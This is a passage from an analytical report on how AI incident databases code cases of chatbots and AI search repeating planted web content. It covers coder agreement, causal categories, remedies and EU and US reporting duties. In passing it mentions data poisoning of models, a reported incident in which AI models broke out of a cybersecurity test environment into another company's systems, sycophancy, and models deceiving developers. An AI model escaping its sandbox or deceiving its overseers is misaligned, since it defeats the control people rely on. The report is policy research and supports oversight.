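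A small sample also makes kappa imprecise. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents and found a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the two rankings may agree no better than chance. For the timing field, a random sample of 100 incidents with 96% agreement would give a 95% interval for kappa of very roughly −0.3 to nearly 1. Such a sample would contain only about three incidents that were not post-deployment, too few to show much about whether coders can recognise them.

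### What other studies have measured

Other recent studies have tested agreement on more incidents, but they asked coders different questions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified how AI agents fail the people who use or encounter them. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) identified the work tasks involved in incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identified the type of risk and the organisation behind the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covered incidents involving children.

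Three studies classified something closer to technical causes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorted failures of language model systems by the part of the system or organisation responsible. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) coded where a defect came from, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) coded the root causes of faults in a working AI service.

| Study | Coders compared | Incidents or records compared | Cohen's kappa |
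|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two authors | 139 | 0.74 to 0.93 across 12 types of failure |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Two annotators; a model with each of them | 300 | 0.76; 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Two researchers; a model with their consensus | 100 | 0.89; 0.76, then 0.97 with a revised prompt |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | The study's "Coder A" and a human coder | 100 | 0.92 |
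| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Coders working before any discussion | 150 | "Acceptable" for harms, "moderate" for failure modes (partly on a related measure, alpha) |
| Bajaj | The author and one outside engineer | 20 | 1.00 |
| *Beyond the Agent Harness* | Two models from the same family | 20 | 0.86 for the origin of the defect |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Engineers' initial and reassigned labels | 31 | 0.89 |

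The high figures show that people can classify AI incidents consistently when the categories are clear. Wang and colleagues reached theirs after revising their categories through more than sixteen rounds and basing each on evidence visible in the reports, not on inferred intentions. One category, "unclear provenance", covers users who cannot tell where information came from, and it had a kappa of 0.92. But a coder can apply this category without knowing who planted a claim or how it reached the model. Wang and colleagues also excluded harms that came solely from companies' data practices or disputes over training data.

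Coders seem to find it harder to agree on how a system failed than on what harm it did. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports agreement on failure modes below the conventional threshold of 0.80 and treats every finding that depends on those codes as provisional. This result is a better precedent for planted content than the higher scores in other studies, because assigning the lifecycle stage and causal agent also requires coders to work out why something happened.

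Coders can also agree because the codebook leaves out the difficult choice. *Whose Risks Count?* has a field for the "AI actor", but coders can only enter an organisation that provided or deployed the system. In the cruise hotline case, they would probably agree on Google, because the scammers who posted the number would not be an option.

Bajaj's perfect score of 20 agreements out of 20 is not conclusive. The true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 83%, using a standard 95% interval, and the outside engineer had written a paper that Bajaj cites, as Bajaj discloses. The ambiguous cases are more informative. In two incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so a coder could choose either the model's error or the legal consequence. Both coders happened to choose the consequence. Coding the lifecycle stage involves much the same choice, between when the fault arose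 and when the harm appeared, and two other coders might not make the same choice.

In *Beyond the Agent Harness*, the two models agreed on the origin of 18 of 20 defects, but for eight of those, both coded the origin as "indeterminate". The study separately reports that they agreed on 10 of the 11 defects for which both named an origin. Coders of planted content should also report agreement separately for cases where both named a route, because "unknown" is often the right value. Models from one family may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

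*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* shows how easy it is to overstate a model's accuracy. The model's kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers refined the prompt, but they tested the new prompt on the same 100 incidents. Some of the gain may be real, though only a test on new incidents could show how much. The revised EU AI Act instructions in the MIT pilot need the same test.

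An agreement test may also cover only part of a pipeline. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators labelled lists of actions that a model had already extracted from one news article per incident, not the articles themselves. In a separate check, another model rated 86.7% of 375 extracted statements as faithful to the source. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a hedge or an attribution, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. Either problem could easily affect the coding of planted content, because many reports on propaganda are in Russian or Ukrainian, and a coder who never sees the word "allegedly" may treat an accusation as an established cause.

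In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, engineers classified real production faults, presumably with better technical evidence than newspaper reports contain. Their result suggests that coders can agree on causes when they have such evidence, but most coders of planted content don't have it.

None of these studies focused on planted web content or asked coders to choose between the person who planted a claim and the system that repeated it. Most gave coders a finished list of incidents. Two coders could agree on how to code each of records 734 and 968 and still give the two records opposite codes, because the difference comes from the choice of event. Wang and colleagues tested the earlier step of deciding which incidents to include, and found a kappa of 0.85 between two people on 50 candidates. They did not test whether coders would draw the same boundary around a propaganda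 campaign.

### A protocol for planted content

The check should begin with the articles, before anyone has created a record. Each coder reads the same articles and writes a one-sentence description of the event. If the descriptions differ, the coders record that disagreement, settle on one event and only then fill in the other fields.

The sample should include at least 100 randomly chosen incidents, to show how the coding performs on ordinary cases, and a second set of perhaps 50 hard cases, such as satire, honest mistakes, audits, long campaigns and incidents with some evidence of the training route. Whoever selects the hard cases should search the text of the reports and not rely only on the published codes, because that would miss any case the software had coded wrongly.

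Results for the two parts should stay separate, because kappa depends on how common each value is. If two timing values were equally common in the hard set, 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92 instead of 0.32. A kappa of 0.92 would be correct for that set but misleading for the whole database. It also helps to set aside about a third of the incidents until the codebook and prompt are final, so that the last test uses cases nobody has used to improve them.

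The coders should work without seeing each other's codes, the published codes or the model's output. At least one of them should have had no part in writing the codebook, because people who have spent months discussing the categories may agree based on assumptions they never wrote down.

A few incidents should have a known answer, such as the hot dog ranking and ChatGPT's answer about the cruise number, which are both retrieval cases. The organisers can give coders only the early news coverage of such cases and check whether they choose the right route or "unknown". There are too few of these cases to estimate accuracy reliably, but they can show when coders agree on a wrong answer, which kappa cannot.

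For each field, the published results should include the number of times each pair of values occurred, the raw agreement, and kappa with its interval. Averaging the results for entity, intent and timing would hide low agreement on one field when agreement on the other two is higher. Agreement on "unknown" should have its own line. If agreement on a field is low, the researchers can clarify the field's definition and test it again on new incidents, or publish the codes as provisional.

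Every code a model assigns needs a log entry with the model's name and version, the full prompt, the date and the reports it was given. Running the model at least three times, as the MIT pilot did, shows which codes change between runs. When a person corrects a code, the log should keep the old value and the reason for the change. If the log were public, outsiders could check whether the first classification of Incident 1187 included a causal agent, which they can now only guess.

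Coders will usually discuss their disagreements and settle on a final code, but they should keep the original codes on file. The AI Incident Database, for example, has a separate page for CSET's scheme as used by one of its annotators. CSET's instructions allow "maybe" when the answer is unclear. Beside each disagreement, the coders should note whether they chose different events, relied on different evidence, interpreted the field differently or made a slip. A clearer definition would help only where they interpreted the field differently. Some disagreements will remain after discussion, especially over whether Google or the scammers were the main cause of a loss. An analyst can then run the count both ways to see whether the result changes.

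## What companies and regulators conclude from the codes

Most companies and regulators see incident records only as totals, charts and news stories about the charts, which they use to decide where a problem lies and who should fix it. The choice of code for cases of planted web content barely changes the totals, but it can reverse what readers conclude from those cases.

### What the totals show

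In the overview of its incident tracker, MIT highlights that the causal codes classify about half of all reported incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. In MIT's yearly figures, the intentional share and the share attributed to people rather than AI systems both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the pre-deployment share was never more than a few percent.

On the AI Incident Database's own site, 42% of 988 incidents are coded as intentional, a lower share than in the tracker. The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents. If half of those are intentional, and both sites use the same codes for the older incidents, then roughly 60% of the incidents missing from the smaller set must be intentional. Most of the missing incidents are recent, which fits the upward trend.

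The rise probably has little to do with planted content. MIT's largest domain is malicious actors, and the vast majority of incidents in it are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. In a typical intentional incident, therefore, someone uses an AI system to make a fake, whereas the cruise scammers only had to post a phone number.

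MIT also reports a falling share for "lack of capability or robustness", which a company could easily misread as a fall in the number of such failures. If they went from 40 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 300, their share would drop from 40% to 20% even though there were more of them. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

### How Time and the World Disasters Report used the data

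The MIT AI Risk Initiative names two publications that have used the tracker, and neither reported the stage or the causal agent.

Booth (2026) compared incident reports by the tracker's risk domains and by type of system in a Time article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video had outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Booth noted that nobody had fully validated the method, and quoted Atherton, the database's editor, saying that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

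Planted content can appear on either side of that comparison. The software put NewsGuard's 2024 audit under misinformation and the Pravda campaign under malicious actors. A few such records could not have produced an eightfold rise, but readers cannot tell from either trend whether chatbots were repeating more propaganda.

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies included one chart from the tracker in its *World Disasters Report 2026*, released in March (IFRC, 2026). According to the caption, the tracker shows how the severity of AI incidents has changed over time, but the chart plots the number of incidents in each risk domain. The tracker rates severity separately. A humanitarian organisation that relied on the caption could conclude that incidents were becoming more serious, when the chart shows only that people had reported more of them. The same chapter cites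 a UN report's advice to ask who is at risk and who should be accountable, but a count by domain cannot show either.

These examples show that published summaries can change the meaning of the data. It is reasonable to worry that someone could draw a wrong lesson from a stage or agent code, but there is no documented case of this.

### Why the literature on risks looks different

MIT's other collection, the AI Risk Repository, applies the same causal fields to 1,612 risks that Slattery and colleagues took from published classifications. The results differ sharply from those for incidents:

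| Field and value | Risks in the literature | Incidents with published codes, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Timing "Other" | 25% | 1% |
| Human | 39% | 28% |
| AI | 41% | 71% |
| Entity "Other" | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 34% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Intent "Other" | 31% | 1% |

Part of the gap in timing comes from what qualifies as an incident, since a flaw in a dataset rarely harms anyone until the system has users. The literature's heavy use of "Other" explains little of the gap, because excluding risks coded "Other" would widen it, putting the literature's pre-deployment share at about 17%.

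The two collections also count different things. A document that warns about deepfake fraud adds one risk to the repository, however common the fraud is, whereas every reported fraud can add an incident to the database. Common harms therefore dominate the incident totals, and most of them involve products in public use. The large difference in "Other" probably arises because someone writing about a general danger can leave open who would cause it and when, while a news story usually names a person or a product.

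Neither percentage measures how often faults enter a system before release, because the post-deployment code can apply to a false claim that a model learned in training. This is easy to miss because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 update describes the causal taxonomy as covering the stage that "the harm stems from", although the timing field is defined by when the risk occurs.

A small share can also include very serious events. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company behind the FineWeb dataset. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) describes this as the most prominent of several recent safety incidents. Under MIT's definition of deployment, an internal test like this would probably count as pre-deployment.

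### The remedy each code suggests

A code for the cause of an incident often implies a remedy. The table gives the most obvious remedy for each code and the main gap that remedy leaves.

| Diagnosis | Obvious remedy | Who would act | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content in the training data | Filter the data | Model developers | Live search, and models people have already downloaded |
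| False content found by search | Block or demote the source | Companies that run AI search | Copies on other sites, and topics with no good source |
| A hostile outsider | Remove the pages and sanction the publisher | Site owners, police, governments | The next supplier, and the product's missing checks |
| A weakness in the AI system | Make it more robust | Model developers | The supply of false content |

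MIT's codes match these diagnoses only loosely. "Pre-deployment" suggests filtering, "Human, Intentional" suggests action against outsiders, and "AI, Unintentional" suggests robustness work. No MIT value stands for retrieval, so the codes are least likely to suggest a change to retrieval, the remedy that best fits the hotline case.

DFRLab recommends auditing large archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before anyone trains models on them. It considers this most urgent for smaller developers and those who release their models' weights, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it strictly.

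Filtering training data does not fix a model that has already been trained. A company that runs such a model on its own servers can still block a particular phone number in the answers, or give the model a reliable page to read. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their planted behaviours. DFRLab therefore goes too far, at least for a model run this way, when it says the only fix is a full and very expensive retrain. Its claim is stronger for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can no longer change their copies.

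A filter that removes known propaganda sites would miss the same false claim on an ordinary forum or in a Wikipedia article. A much broader filter would catch more but could remove accurate writing about the claim, including fact-checks that help a model reject it.

Blocking a source at retrieval is cheaper and faster than changing the model. DFRLab notes that a company can blacklist an offending domain when the system answers. This works best against a network like Pravda, whose sites contain little useful material. It works poorly against the hotline scam, because the scammers posted on review sites and message boards that also hold useful material.

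GDI's small test of excluding sites from Claude's searches suggests that blocking sources may not change the answers, even when it removes those sources. After blocking a source, a company should therefore measure false answers as well as how often the source still appears.

Ranking sources has a similar limit. Google could put vetted business data above forum posts when someone searches for a cruise line's phone number. But if only Russian media have written about a village, there may be no better page to promote, and the system would have to tell the user that it found no reliable source. Chatbots seem to do this less than they used to, since those in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining to answer by August 2025.

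Takedowns and sanctions are the natural response to outsiders who lied on purpose. They can also help the companies, as when TildeOpen's developers used the EU's sanctions as a list of sites to remove. But a government cannot sanction scammers it cannot identify, and there is nobody to punish for the bee story and other jokes. Removing a post does not stop scammers from writing another, and copies remain in archives and models.

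The larger danger of a "Human, Intentional" code is that readers may think there was nothing the company could have done. Booth's article describes a case where the company plainly could have acted. People were using xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women and minors, and a coder could reasonably name those users as the main cause. After an uproar, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing.

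The EU's July 2026 amending law on EUR-Lex addresses both the user's and the company's part in that kind of harm. It prohibits using an AI system to make certain sexual material. It also covers systems whose design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, if they lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". Those measures must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people have observed or reported. The rule does not apply to fake phone numbers, but it shows that a legislator can treat a person's bad intent and a company's missing safeguard as separate failings. By that standard, newspaper reports about fake hotlines would matter a great deal, because the company could learn from them about a problem it could correct.

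Making the AI system more robust means training or designing it to compare sources, detect when only one site makes a claim, and express uncertainty. It is the only one of these remedies that would help equally with a lie, a joke and an honest mistake. But the label "AI" doesn't specify what needs to improve. A team could train a model for months to ignore hidden instructions, and it could still repeat a scammer's number. Improving the model's judgement also doesn't reduce the amount of false content that other systems will read.

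### How companies describe the cause

The two companies in the hotline case gave different explanations. OpenAI referred to abusive pages that had since disappeared, which suggests that outsiders and a delay in the search index caused the failure. Google's remark about rarer queries, which it also made in reply to NPR's tests, suggests that the cause was gaps in what search can find.

Both explanations may be accurate, but both leave out the decision to answer such questions from the open web. OpenAI's account suggests that the next step is to remove more pages, and Google's suggests that it is to cover more queries. Neither step would require the company to check phone numbers before showing them. A coder should therefore use these statements as evidence about the route, which the company knows best, and more cautiously as evidence about the main cause.

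Companies do not always blame outsiders. OpenAI blamed its own training changes for GPT-4o's excessive flattery, and it publicly disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. But no outsider caused either of those failures. Two statements about one scam are too few to show how companies usually explain failures caused by planted content.

News coverage can shift attention to whichever company is most visible. Atherton told Booth that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta without identifying the tools the scammers used. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Counts of the companies named in reports are therefore better evidence of where people saw the harm than of which product helped cause it.

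### What investigators look for

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The researchers argued that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions, and that organisations then try to fix those causes.

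They studied manuals rather than matched investigations of the same accident, so they did not measure the size of the effect. Still, their argument fits the large gap between Hadan and colleagues' results and MIT's, since the question about the causal agent differs between the two schemes.

The remedies available can also influence which causes investigators identify. When the same researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for a 2010 paper, they found that many investigations stopped at causes for which a remedy was already available. A company with a well-staffed team for removing abusive pages might similarly stop its inquiry once it found an abusive page. Someone reviewing the company's account should ask whether the company also examined why the system relied on the page.

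### The same records coded both ways

Recoding three records from the AI Incident Database in two ways shows how much the choice of agent matters. The records are NewsGuard's 2024 audit (734), the Pravda campaign (968) and the cruise hotline scam (1187). The published codes give opposite agents for 734 and 968 and none for 1187. The first recoding assigns all three to whoever planted the content, and the second assigns them to the AI system. Adding 1187 raises the number of coded incidents from 988 to 989.

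| | Published codes | Content supplier named in all three | AI system named in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents: "Human" | 28.4% | 28.6% | 28.3% |
| All incidents: "AI" | 70.7% | 70.6% | 70.9% |
| All incidents: "Intentional" | 42.1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| The three planted-content records | One "Human, Intentional"; one "AI, Unintentional"; one blank | All "Human, Intentional" | All "AI, Unintentional" |
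| Apparent lesson for planted content | Unclear | Pursue the people who plant it | Improve the systems that repeat it |

Each total differs by at most about a third of a percentage point between the two recodings, so someone reading MIT's charts would see no change. But filtering the database for planted content would show every case changing from a deliberate human act to an accident by an AI system, even though the evidence is the same.

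Even an extreme change to the timing codes for these three incidents would also barely change the headline figure. If a coder dates them by when the harm appeared, 2.2% of all incidents are pre-deployment. If the coder dates them by when the fault entered, and assumes that all three falsehoods came through training, the figure rises to 2.5%. That assumption only illustrates an extreme case, and it is almost certainly wrong for the hotline scam, where the evidence points to search.

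If planted content became common, the totals would become sensitive to the choice of agent. In a database of this size, that choice could move the "Human" share by five points with about 50 such records. In a single year with 350 incidents, 18 would be enough. MIT's rising yearly share of human causes could then partly reflect a change in how coders treat planted content. MIT should therefore say when it changes its instructions and recode earlier years the same way, as it plans to do with the full database.

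### The case for coarse codes

The tracker's makers built it to help policymakers and researchers follow trends across more reports than people could classify by hand, not to decide who was to blame for a particular loss. Simon Mylius told Booth that the AI Incident Database's lack of a comprehensive structure made it very difficult to see patterns across the whole dataset. He is now working with the database and a group at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance organisation, on methods for interpreting the data, drawing on disease surveillance.

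The comparison with disease is a good one because health officials can follow a flu outbreak without knowing who infected each patient, and their figures would be useless if they waited to find out. Mylius also argues that some harms, such as disinformation and the loss of privacy, look minor in any single incident but are significant in total. Only a count across many incidents can reveal these harms, and even a rough code makes counting possible.

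Errors also matter less in a total if they fall in both directions. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative tested models on the EU's risk levels, the field where the models did worst, 43% of the errors put the risk too high and 57% put it too low, so many would cancel out in a chart.

Errors in the causal codes for planted content may not cancel out, because they can all depend on what journalists are investigating. If journalists publish audits of chatbots one year and expose propaganda networks the next, the software will probably code many cases as "AI" in the first year and similar falsehoods as "Human" in the second. The resulting trend in the chart would come from the change in reporting, and adding more records would not remove it.

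Sidhu and colleagues consider several taxonomies useful because each helps answer a different question. They also note that people disagree about whether incident reports should support causal analysis or only identify events that deserve investigation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* likewise puts the policy goal first among the seven choices that shape a reporting system. MIT's codes are suited to identifying events to investigate. If they show a growing group of incidents, a regulator can draw a few dozen cases from it, read the sources, and fill in the several-cause form before choosing a remedy.

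### Reporting duties in the European Union

Mandatory reports could give regulators better evidence than news articles, since only the company can see its training data and search logs. But existing reporting laws were written for events much more serious than most false answers.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, must have "directly or indirectly" led to one of these harms:

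- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The words "or indirectly" make this test quite different from MIT's entity field. The test can apply even if the company was not the main cause, and the company does not have to decide what the main cause was. If a doctor follows wrong advice that an AI system took from a false page, the system may have led indirectly to the harm, even though the page's author and the doctor also played a part. A company could not escape the duty just by showing that an outsider had planted the page. The definition does not cover near misses, such as a false answer that someone caught in time.

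Article 73 of the Act applies the definition to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in full effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Since Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

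Companies also need to know how the Commission interprets the definition. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* dates the draft guidance on Article 73 to 26 September 2025. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on serious incidents among the documents the Commission planned to develop in 2026. A provider should check for a final text before relying on the draft.

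Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This duty does not depend on the high-risk dates. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has also begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

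The Omnibus also makes the AI Office more important for AI search. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems integrated into very large online search engines. It will also receive serious incident reports. Google AI Overviews seems to fall into both categories, because Google builds the model and runs the search engine. ChatGPT falls into at least the first. If planted content caused a serious incident through either product, the Office would therefore receive the report and could compare it with others.

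### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

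New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

SB 53 could realistically cover planted content only as harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. The law also excludes risks from information a model gives if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere, and a chatbot that repeats a planted web page is giving almost exactly that kind of information.

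LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, says the state laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach, in which one company's models broke into another company's systems. Laws that may not cover such a breach are very unlikely to cover a fake customer service number. Where the laws do apply, LawAI says, they require "only the scantest of information".

### Would planted content trigger a report?

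The table applies these laws to four events. We assume that the high-risk rules had taken effect and, for the EU columns, that the events happened in the EU. The triage and power grid cases are hypothetical.

| Event | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer loses $768 to a fake hotline number in an AI summary | No; the system is not high-risk and the loss is small | Almost certainly not | No |
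| Chatbots repeat propaganda in a test | No | No, because the test harmed nobody | No |
| A hospital's emergency triage system relies on a false web page and a patient dies | Yes, within ten days | Possibly, if such a model contributed | Very unlikely |
| False content leads an AI system to disrupt a power grid seriously and irreversibly | Yes, within two days, if the system is high-risk | Possibly | Only if the disruption met the catastrophic threshold |

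Ordinary planted content would therefore almost never reach a regulator through these duties. Booth notes that only the most serious AI incidents in general meet the thresholds in the EU and California. A propaganda campaign is the least certain case. If chatbots misled voters across a country, someone might argue that this breached obligations protecting fundamental rights, but they would have to identify the obligation and show that the AI system led to the breach.

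The Omnibus also narrows the high-risk category slightly. AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience do not count as safety components, so a help chatbot inside a regulated product would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

Where a reporting duty does apply, the company that provides the system would file the report. Neither the people who planted the content nor the forum that carried it has a duty to report. In the triage case, the hospital would be the deployer and would have to tell the provider. The AI Incident Database's vocabulary could mislead a lawyer, because its records list scammers as deployers. Under the AI Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which scammers do not do by posting a phone number on a message board.

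The provider may depend on a model from another company. Under the amended Act, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it clearly ruled out such a change. A developer that knew its model could recite a false article from its training data would arguably have to disclose this. For planted content, such disclosure may be more useful than a report after the event, because it could reach the next company before anyone was hurt.

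A provider also has to notice the incident. A study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Planted content is probably harder for a monitor to detect than most problems. The system finds a page, summarises it accurately and answers politely, so nothing in the logs looks wrong until a victim complains.

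The Commission's draft template for reports then includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive causes to a final report. A provider could answer truthfully that nothing had gone wrong with the system and that an outsider had published a false page. The OECD's proposed framework is better on this point. It includes a question about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, has categories for intentional misuse, human error and overreliance, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model and the system. For planted content, a regulator should also ask the provider for the pages the system read before it answered and for any check that could have rejected them, because only the provider is likely to have both.
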